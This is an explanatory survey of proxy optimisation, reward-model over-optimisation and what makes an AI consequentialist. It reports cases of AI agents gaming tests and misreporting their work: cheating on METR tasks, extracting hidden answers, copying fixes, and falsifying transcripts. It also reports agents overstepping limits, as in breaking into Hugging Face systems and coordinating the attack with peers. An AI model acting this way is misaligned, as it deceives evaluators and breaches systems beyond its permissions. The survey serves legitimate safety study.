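The early-stopping rule halts the optimiser when its next step would break this condition. If θ is 60 degrees, the optimiser may move at an angle of up to 30 degrees from the proxy's direction, so it stops when it reaches the wall in the example.

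Stopping there can prevent further progress toward the target. If the target had been 60 degrees south of east, the slide along the wall would have been only 15 degrees from the target's direction and almost entirely beneficial. The rule gives up this gain because it is designed to prevent losses for every possible target within the angle. In the experiments, early stopping prevented all of the Goodhart failures but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average.

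The rule also needs a reliable value for θ, which measures how wrong the proxy is. Maier and colleagues argue that for general-purpose AI nobody can find the breaking point in advance. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* considers the simpler policy of watching for things to get worse and stopping when they do, which needs no such number. But it can be hard to tell whether a complex target is rising or falling, some effects arrive late, and the target may fall for reasons unrelated to the optimisation.

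### How large the loss is

Suppose an AI system divides a budget of 10 between two goods, in amounts a and b. The target is √a + √b, so both goods matter and each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The proxy is √a, because nobody measured the second good. The system starts from an even split, (5, 5), and maximizes the proxy by spending everything on the first good, (10, 0). The proxy rises from 2.24 to 3.16, while the target falls from 4.47 to 3.16.

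The system takes resources away from the second good because the proxy doesn't reward leaving them there, not because harming that good is useful in itself. The table shows what happens if we change one part of the example at a time and again let the system raise the proxy as far as the budget allows.

| Version | Target at the start | Target at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4.47 | 3.16 |
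| Target is a + b | 10 | 10 |
| Target is 3√a + √b | 8.94 | 9.49 |
| Start is (2, 2), with 6 units unspent | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| Proxy is 2√a + √b | 4.47 | 4.24 |
| Target is log a + log b | 3.22 | falls without limit |

If the goods don't have diminishing returns, a unit of one fully replaces a unit of the other, so the target doesn't fall. The target improves if the unmeasured good matters much less than the measured one. It also ends higher than it started if the system begins with unused resources, but it peaks along the way. It reaches 4.24 once the system has put the spare units into the first good, then drops to 3.16 once the system has moved all the units from the second good to the first. If the two goods drew on separate resources, raising one would not lower the other.

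The fifth row matters most for the general argument. Its proxy includes both goods but gives the first twice the weight it should have. Full optimisation leads to (8, 2), where the target is only about 5% below its maximum. In this example, then, leaving a good out does far more damage than giving it the wrong weight, and the premise that specifications are imperfect covers both errors.

The last row shows that unlimited losses come from the target function. The budget and proxy are the same, but the target now falls without limit as the second good approaches zero. The logarithm describes goods like food better than the square root does, because a person can do without a little food more easily than without all of it.

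*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves general versions of these results. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The proxy includes only some of these attributes. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it a little further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

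This need not be a disaster, as the third row of the table shows. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The main condition, compactness, means roughly that a world pushed far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can satisfy this condition. Some omitted attribute must also have a low enough minimum. In the logarithmic example, a law that guaranteed at least one unit of the second good would keep the target from falling below 2.2. If the guaranteed minimum were 0.01 units, the target would fall to −2.3.

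Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers can include two of these in the proxy, and whichever two they choose, the system eventually leaves people worse off than at the start.

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because it implies only what would happen if the minimum were low enough. It is also too strong because it excludes every target with a limit on how bad things can get. The square-root target has such a limit and still fell by nearly a third.

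The paper's thesis is conditional, although its title suggests a blanket rejection of proxies. It depends on what Neth calls Actual Balance, the condition that some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every possible world where that feature is at its minimum is worse than today's. When this holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves us worse off than doing nothing. The even split meets the condition, because no allocation that gives the second good nothing can score above 3.16. The start at (2, 2) doesn't meet it, and full optimisation from there is better than doing nothing.

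Actual Balance is plausible in many ordinary cases. In Neth's example, an academic department trying to publish more papers might accept slightly less significance in exchange, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing all of it. The theorem doesn't establish how soon the decline begins, however, and Neth allows that optimising a proxy may improve things in the short run.

These results also assume that nobody changes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular changes can avoid the loss if the proxy always covers the attributes where extra resources currently do the most good, and if the system doesn't waste resources or move too fast for people to react. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on the target at some point, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy. This is a fair objection to the exact theorem,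 but in practice people often notice that something has got worse without having measured it beforehand, and even a late correction limits the damage that a fixed proxy would do.

### Claims about every proxy

Critics often complain that supporters of the universal claim assert it without arguing for it. Supporters say the gap between measured behaviour and human values is large, so optimisation will exploit it, but this restates the conclusion unless they can show that a gap of that size leads to failure. Suppose a well-meaning friend became ten times more intelligent. The friend's values don't match ours exactly, yet it's far from obvious that the change would be bad for us. We also know more about a friend than their behaviour, because we understand in general how people work. Supporters reply that greater ability magnifies mistakes, and point to rulers who meant well and did enormous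 harm, though historians could dispute whether those rulers did mean well.

Maier and colleagues begin their argument by questioning the assumption that a trained model satisfies its training objective. The network may be unable to represent the best solution, it learns from limited data, and training stops before it finds the best available settings. Together with errors in the objective itself, these limits always leave some discrepancy between what the developers intended and what the model does. They then turn to the statistical results on heavy-tailed error, and conclude that the harmful case, where more optimisation lowers the target, is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. Since nobody can tell beforehand at what point this harm will begin, they want a principled limit on optimisation.

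The argument is weakest in its claim that proxy failure is the default. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical results hold only for particular families of distributions, and that nobody can observe the tail of the discrepancy. They think the tail is probably heavy because the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. That is a reason for concern, but being unable to observe the tail isn't evidence that it is heavy.

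One of their three sources of error may also make proxy failure less likely. A model that falls short of the best possible score has been optimised less, which may keep it away from the proxy's worst mistakes. One limit they propose, stopping training early, deliberately creates the same kind of shortfall. They would leave a safety margin, but if nobody can locate the point where the proxy fails, it is hard to know whether any margin is wide enough.

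*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more formal argument about objectives that score only outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. It calls these objectives consequentialist, a term that describes the scoring rule and leaves open how the system thinks. The argument doesn't cover training a model to imitate people, because that training scores actions directly.

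Marklund and colleagues compare two ways of acting without any information about what the designers want. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective, probably leaving very little that people value. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes. The danger comes from competence, because an incompetent system with the same bad objective does little harm.

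To avoid catastrophe, the designers must convey enough information about their preferences to pick out one of the rare good outcomes. Marklund and colleagues measure this information in bits. With k bits of feedback, designers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ objectives. They argue that the number of bits needed for a safe objective is impractically large, and that this applies to any objective that current industrial methods produce.

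The argument relies heavily on two assumptions. One is that almost all outcomes are worth close to nothing, so missing the good ones is as bad as aiming at random. The other is that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest proxy score. If either is false, a rough description of what people want might be good enough. The argument also depends on how much information is impractical to provide, since developers already train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people value.

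Even on these assumptions, the conclusion applies only to very capable agents with a fixed objective. Marklund and colleagues say that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that developers can typically fix the objective. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results. So their model supports a version of "every proxy fails under enough pressure", but it also includes a range of pressure in which optimisation is worthwhile.

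Kovarik and colleagues state the most extreme version, that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They call this Extinction-level Goodhart's Law and don't claim that it is true. They distinguish this weak version, which concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation, from a quantitative version that would specify how much optimisation is too much. The weak version could be true even if no AI system ever came close to the dangerous level.

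The argument goes further than the four premises. It starts with imperfect specification and adds that a system with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to disrupt its environment, because it can use almost anything as a resource. People depend on their bodies and their environment, so enough disruption would kill them. It also holds that restrictions on the system would eventually fail, because the system could act through people, copy itself, dismantle the restrictions or do something nobody had foreseen.

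Kovarik and colleagues then ask what a formal model would need in order to test this argument. It can't treat "harm" or "human" as building blocks, since how hard they are to define is part of the dispute. Almost every part of the modelled world must be open to change, and human extinction must be a possible outcome. The model must also give the system at least one of the ways around restrictions that the argument describes. Finally, it must be simple enough for experts to find strategies and prove that they are close to the best.

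By this standard, the two-good budget is uninformative about extinction. The second good is a number we put into the model by hand, and the system can only move money between two accounts. The attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model have the same problem. These models show how an omitted good can decline when it competes with a measured one, but they can't show whether a real system could also take everything else away from people. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model rich enough to answer that question may be too complicated for anyone to solve. If so, the danger could be real even though current scientific methods can't detect it.

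## Reward hacking and over-optimisation in trained systems

A theorem can show that a proxy might fail, but researchers need experiments to measure how often proxies fail in trained systems. In some experiments, they gradually optimise a language model against a reward model and measure how the target changes. In others, they give frontier models (the most capable models of their time) automatically scored tasks and check whether the models cheat.

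### Over-optimising a reward model

Tracking human approval as a target is expensive because people have to judge new outputs at every level of optimisation. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, and this "gold" model defined the target. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the comparisons. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

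The gold score rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R the gain in gold score. These formulas fitted the curves:

Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gains and β determines how quickly they fade. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

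Overshooting the peak gold score is much easier when training a model with RL than when selecting among its outputs. With best-of-n selection, the score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the divergence. If the peak came at n = 100, losing the whole gain would take about five million samples, assuming the formula held that far out. With RL, the score returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. This distance grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would lose the whole gain.

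Larger reward models had a smaller β, while in RL α hardly changed with size. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at about 7.4 nats. Reducing β to 0.4 moves the peak to about 20 nats and raises it by about a third. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger model did not exploit the proxy sooner. It started out better and gained less from optimisation, but both models' gold scores peaked at nearly the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

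In these experiments, a KL penalty had only the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though the researchers thought this result might depend on their settings. Their method also can't detect any gap between the gold model and what people want, because it measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model.

### More data and a higher ceiling

Over-optimisation also occurs in some newer methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward model. The RL formula fits the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Models trained this way, especially small ones, tend to exaggerate simple features such as length. Correcting for length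 didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the outcome, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They show that if response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, moving K nats from the starting model can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K), however the model chooses its responses. To prove this, they show that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, then choose t = √(2K)/σ, which minimises the bound.

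The data impose a limit of their own. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and reveal nothing about any others, so they can't support a bigger gain than picking the very best of those 2M. Together, the limits give

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2M)})

This is the most generous case, in which every response in the data is a possible answer to every prompt. Even then, 600 comparisons can support a gain of at most about 3.8 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, that limit rises by a little over a third, to about 5.2.

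To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, then had it choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The best gold score each proxy could reach rose in line with √(log M), as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxies, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiment hardly distinguishes the two, but it clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or its square root. The pattern persisted when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels. They didn't train a language model by RL, so the rule for data remains untested in that setting.

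In their theory, the best possible proxy gives each response its expected quality given the comparisons. If a model maximises that proxy, its average proxy score equals its average gold score, so further optimisation eventually stops improving the gold score but never lowers it. Limited data therefore can't explain the falling curves by itself. The reward model must also overrate responses on which it has little data, which a better reward model might avoid. This weakens the argument that imperfect feedback inevitably leads to harm, although nobody has yet built the ideal proxy.

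### Cheating on tests of frontier models

A language model that only writes text can exploit a scorer's mistakes by accident. An agent that runs programs can also examine the scorer or interfere with it, as Gao and colleagues had feared. This has become a practical problem for METR, an organisation that tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks. It estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

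In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how these attempts are treated.

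| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of these treatments measures the model's real ability. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for measuring a very capable model. This implies that the model cheated every time it tried those tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its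 rivals.

*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a post on LessWrong, compares five older models in four scenarios, including a chess game and a threatened shutdown. OpenAI's o3 hacked by far the most, often even when instructed not to. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 hacked less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models don't always hack more. The comparison is small, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both the judge and one of the models tested.

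### Motive in the Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case of reward hacking happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a particular vulnerability, which the agent has to exploit to obtain a secret string known as a flag.

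OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts and reached a slightly different conclusion. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was less important to them.

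The agents didn't much need the answers, because they had already worked out how to generate the flags. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained by the intended method. They hoped records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer decided which flags to reject.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its flag, so the break-in did nothing to improve the agents' scores. In the textbook case of Goodhart's law, a process finds a flaw in the proxy and exploits it. These agents already had what they needed to exploit a real flaw, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they found the flag, and spent days trying to get around that check. They were optimising for their own idea of the proxy,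 which they had formed partly by reading the benchmark's paper and public code.

Wijk and colleagues found that some agents joined the attack for reasons other than passing their own task. These agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the research on cheating would be useful to the group and were inclined to help their peers. These findings rely heavily on what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which may not fully explain why they acted. OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information, though the investigators say they noted any redactions that were important to their conclusions.

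OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, although the great majority involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI adds that cheating can be hard to distinguish in training from the shortcuts developers often want an agent to find.

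Difficulty seems to have been an important trigger for cheating. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved across many attempts, and some of these may be impossible. The agents communicated through an improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part. This is consistent with agents starting by doing the work and turning to cheating when they get stuck.

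OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. The low participation rate may have more to do with opportunity than restraint. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace quickly joined in.

### Pressure from developers

Developers can also optimise for a score by choosing which models to release and which results to advertise. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of each problem and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Developers routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores when they released new models, which gave them a reason to prefer models that scored well.

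In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the problems, the tests rejected correct fixes that lacked a particular detail, such as a function name that wasn't in the description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

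Those faults alone aren't Goodhart failures. A bad test rejects good code whether or not anyone is trying to raise the score, and it makes a model look worse than it is. Training contamination is a separate problem that can raise scores, because developers train models on public code that includes the original fixes for the benchmark problems. OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for at least some problems. A developer could cause this without aiming for a high score, and the audit doesn't show that anyone trained on the answers deliberately.

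Goodhart's law becomes relevant when people select models using a benchmark that has faulty tests and whose answers have appeared in training data. If a test requires a function name that the description omits, a model that has memorised the original fix has a large advantage over one that has to guess. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved only the other problems would score at most 83.6%. The best score had already reached 80.9%. At that level, choosing the highest scorer increasingly means choosing the model that has memorised the most answers. OpenAI found some evidence of this. Models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to solve them, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

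OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

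Some of these tasks have the opposite fault, with tests that check too little and accept incomplete fixes. The agents judged this to be the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4%. Without these tasks, about 23% to 25% of the benchmark is still broken. That roughly agrees with an independent audit of the whole benchmark in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which found 15% to 24% of it unsolvable.

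These figures make the top score look suspicious. A model that solved every sound task and passed every task with weak tests would score about 75% to 77%. To reach 80.3%, it would have to guess requirements that the description omitted or get the answers some other way. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to their code. Such copying is reward hacking during the test, unlike contamination, which happens in training.

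### What repairs and instructions can do

If models cheat by looking up answers, developers can remove the answers. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes such an experiment by Cursor, which makes coding agents. Cursor's researchers examined how Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest setting, solved tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web. When the researchers blocked access to the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

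Looked-up answers had therefore accounted for about 55 percentage points of the score, but removing them lowered it by only 14. If the model still solved the tasks it had solved honestly before, it could also solve about three quarters of those it had been looking up. It seems to have copied mostly because the answers were available, not because it couldn't do the work. Some of the drop may also come from losing access to legitimate documentation. The result needs some caution because Cursor sells a competing model, though Hyrax reports that the score of Cursor's own model fell by a similar amount.

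Instructions can also make a large difference. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The tendency could be more than 100 times lower with the system prompt (standing instructions given before a task) and agent software that customers use than with the simpler prompts OpenAI uses in research. OpenAI found that a second model reviewing the agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

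This is the best evidence that severe reward hacking is much rarer in ordinary use than in stripped-down tests. But the results are preliminary, and we can't infer from a hundredfold reduction how often the behaviour still occurs. The experiment measured attacks on infrastructure, so it doesn't show a similar reduction in ordinary shortcuts such as looking up an answer. Other evidence suggests that prompts affect reward hacking but don't always prevent it. METR thinks the wording of its tasks may affect how often models cheat, and the LessWrong comparison found that models were quite sensitive to changes in the prompt. However, o3 still often hacked when told not to.

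Removing impossible tasks would probably also help, because the agents often discussed them before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI tries to fix faulty tasks in training, but says that at its scale it can't ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. For reward models, the comparable fix is to collect new human judgements as the language model changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing RL training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β·d·log k to the final gold score, so four rounds would add twice as much as two. They assumed without testing that α and β stay the same from round to round.

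Developers also can't easily tell whether a repair has worked. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed, but this can't include hacks that nobody noticed. METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR warned that a future model that visibly misbehaved much less could be more worrying, since training might have taught it to avoid detection.

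Anyone who estimates a cheating rate from transcripts has to trust that the transcripts are accurate, and the two accounts of the Hugging Face incident show how difficult that is to settle. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to falsify an agent's record of its actions affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Both reports describe agents trying to fool automated scorers, with little or no sign that they tried to deceive people.

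### What "pervasive" can mean

OpenAI says that reward hacking is present in all current frontier language models, but that doesn't mean they hack most of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on every attempt at several of METR's long tasks, while most of the agents in the ExploitGym runs never joined the attack. The rate of cheating can change greatly with the model, the tasks or the instructions.

Too much optimisation against a reward model can reverse the gains, but how much is too much depends on the reward model and its data. Moderate selection improved the answers in most of the cases Gui and colleagues tested. The measurements support the claim that proxies commonly have exploitable flaws, and that capable systems often find them when the intended work is very hard or an answer is accessible. They don't show that every proxy fails, or that moderate optimisation usually leads to failure.

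A low rate of cheating can still matter when developers run very many agents. If an agent cheats once in a thousand tasks, a million tasks will contain about a thousand cases. The cases may not be independent either, because agents that can communicate can learn from each other. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent set up the main message board, and within days about 1,200 agents were using it.

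## What it means to call a mind consequentialist

A model that looks up an answer instead of working it out might have considered several ways to get a high score and picked the easiest. Or it might be repeating a habit that training rewarded, without predicting the results. People who expect capable AI systems to be consequentialists expect them to choose actions in the first way, so we need to know what must happen inside a system for the word to apply.

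### Predicting, ranking and choosing

The usual definition comes from *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on alignment. By this definition, a consequentialist system predicts the outcomes of different actions, ranks those outcomes, searches for an action that leads to a highly ranked one, and then takes that action. Arbital's example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. The inference that this AI would try to become more intelligent holds only if it can predict that doing so would lead to more paperclips, and if that prediction affects what it does.

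When the predictions are uncertain, an agent needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which it prefers. Suppose a coding agent can make a small patch that certainly fixes one bug, or attempt a rewrite that has an even chance of fixing ten bugs or breaking the program. It prefers ten fixes to one, and one fix to a broken program, but it can't choose from that ranking alone. If ten fixes are worth 10, one fix is worth 1 and a broken program is worth 0, the rewrite is worth 5 on average and the agent should attempt it. If a broken program is worth −20, the rewrite is worth −5 on average and the agent should make the patch. A rule that gives each outcome a number like this is called a utility function.

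The definition doesn't specify which outcome the mind prefers or how much of the world its predictions cover. A chess program that looks many moves ahead is a consequentialist only about the chessboard. People can plan across domains. In Arbital's example, a chess move wins a game, which wins a tournament, and the prize money pays for a rental car to fetch milk from the supermarket. Arguments about dangerous AI mostly concern systems that can also plan across domains.

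Philosophers use the same word for a family of moral theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, act-consequentialism holds, roughly, that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. This is a view about what makes acts right, whereas a paperclip maximiser needs no moral views. People who hold the view may get better results from good habits than from calculation. A forum post, *‘Consequentialism’ is being used to mean several different things*, describes a third use, the habit of deciding by explicitly estimating probabilities and benefits, as a donor might when comparing charities. A chess player who rejects a move because it loses the queen is choosing by predicted outcome without making such estimates.

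### Results without a search

Natural selection has produced spiders whose webs catch prey, although nothing in the process predicted that they would. Arbital calls this pseudoconsequentialism. The term also covers a rat that has learned a series of turns through a maze and a system trained by RL to play Pong. The Pong system may only be repeating paddle movements that won before.

We can't tell from a system's results whether it is searching for a way to reach a goal or repeating learned behavior until its environment changes. If someone blocks a corridor in the maze, a rat that has learned only the turns will run into the barrier, while a rat that can plan will look for another route. Natural selection did not immediately respond when people started using birth control, because it had shaped human desires in an environment where sex usually led to children.

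In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a written dialogue between the alignment researchers Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott, Gillen turns this into a test. He counts an algorithm as consequentialist if it keeps a system on course towards an outcome when new obstacles appear. To apply the test, observers need to see the system overcome many different obstacles, and they need to know its history, because a response that looks inventive may be one it has used before. MacDermott is less sure that we can infer the algorithm from competent behaviour. He thinks a language model might become competent at long tasks by getting better at running the same kind of algorithm it already runs.

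### Memorised plans and fresh ones

Gillen describes a spectrum of algorithms, from programs that repeat a memorised sequence of actions to programs that choose every action on the spot by working backwards from a target outcome. Programs in between have memorised more abstract patterns, which work in new situations that are similar enough to the old ones. For example, a coding agent might remember the exact fix for one error message, or a general method for finding errors in unfamiliar code.

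A chess system can do much of the work of choosing moves before the game starts. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish, a search-based engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these roughly 15 billion estimates. The network scores each legal move once, and the program plays the highest-scoring one without exploring the replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches one that wasn't in the training data.

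Searching during the game still helps. Ruoss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against itself. Its rating in their tournament was 2418 using only its value estimates and 2858 with 400 search simulations per move added. By the standard rating formula, the version with search should take about 93% of the points in games between the two.

The network without search meets the definition in a weak sense, since it predicts each move's chance of winning and picks the best. But Stockfish had already worked out where the moves lead. A network can also search internally when the program around it doesn't. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes evidence that Leela's networks have learned to look ahead. In puzzles with a single winning move, the middle layers of the network often find that move, and then the final layer replaces it with a safer one. *The Algorithm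 Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes this as learned priors overriding look-ahead. In these cases the network predicts well but doesn't act on the prediction, so it fails the last part of the definition.

### Caring about how things happen

A system can plan well and still have preferences about more than the result. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, distinguishes preferences about the state of the world after a plan is over from preferences that can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, he sketches an AI that rates each plan on whether there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and on whether humans will remain in control, then combines the ratings and picks a plan that does well on both.

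A preference for humans staying in control throughout can't be reduced to a ranking of final states. An AI that only wanted humans to end up in control could take power now and return it much later. Suppose two plans lead to exactly the same final state, but humans lose control for a while under one of them. A pure consequentialist, which cares only about final states, has no reason to prefer either plan, whereas the AI Byrnes describes prefers the one in which humans never lose control. Byrnes points out that people have preferences of both kinds and still invented rocket engines.

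Byrnes (2025) adds in *Foom & Doom 2* that an AI may follow a preference about how to act wholeheartedly, rather than grudgingly while looking for loopholes, just as someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend may put all their intelligence into it. A commenter replies that the agent will look for loopholes anyway, because a loophole is a clever way to satisfy all its preferences at once. People who are disgusted by handling insects, for example, are usually happy for someone else to do it. An AI that objected only to committing murder itself might similarly build another AI without that objection. Byrnes answers that wanting humans to remain continuously in control is a preference about the world, regardless of who is acting, so the AI would have reason to pass it on to any successor.

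### Goals that depend on the context

MacDermott distinguishes two meanings of "goal-directed". In the first, a system works capably towards the same goal in every context. In the second, a system can work capably towards goals, but the context determines which goal it pursues, if any. He thinks high capability implies only the second.

His example is an AI that can complete a six-month research project in machine learning. It sets objectives, tests ideas and revises its plans, using only the computers its developers have given it. It could hack into a server to get more computing power, but it sees no reason to. The goal of finishing the project explains which experiments it runs, but not why it runs experiments instead of stealing resources.

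MacDermott meant that an AI trained on human examples might never consider the theft, because it has only learned to combine the kinds of tactics people use. It could understand how to take over a server without using that knowledge when it plans. The same system might choose chess moves by looking ahead and jokes by repeating ones it has heard. From the outside, an AI that never considers the theft looks like it has a mixed preference, and Gillen at first took MacDermott to mean that. He suggested that the AI might have a rule against certain strategies, which would be part of what it wants.

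Gillen argues that a limit on what the system considers would probably not last as the system improves, because a good researcher notices gaps in its own ideas and tries to fill them. A limit that is part of the system's goal would be more robust.

### Six test cases

These distinctions often give different verdicts on the same system.

| Case | Reliably reaches an outcome? | Searches for actions? | Makes fresh plans? | Cares only about outcomes? | Same goal everywhere? |
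|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | Has no preferences | Has no goal |
| Natural selection | In a stable environment | No | No | Has no preferences | Has no goal |
| Chess engine with tree search | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Only in chess |
| Chess network without explicit search | Yes | Possibly | Mostly not | Yes | Only in chess |
| Person keeping a costly promise | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
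| Language model writing code | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Unclear | Unclear |

A thermostat keeps a room warm through very different nights by switching on the heating when the air around it is too cold. It does this without predicting anything, so if someone puts a lamp beside it, it leaves the heating off while the room freezes. Any foresight came from the designer. Arbital treats air conditioners similarly, as machines that people selected because running them produces cold air.

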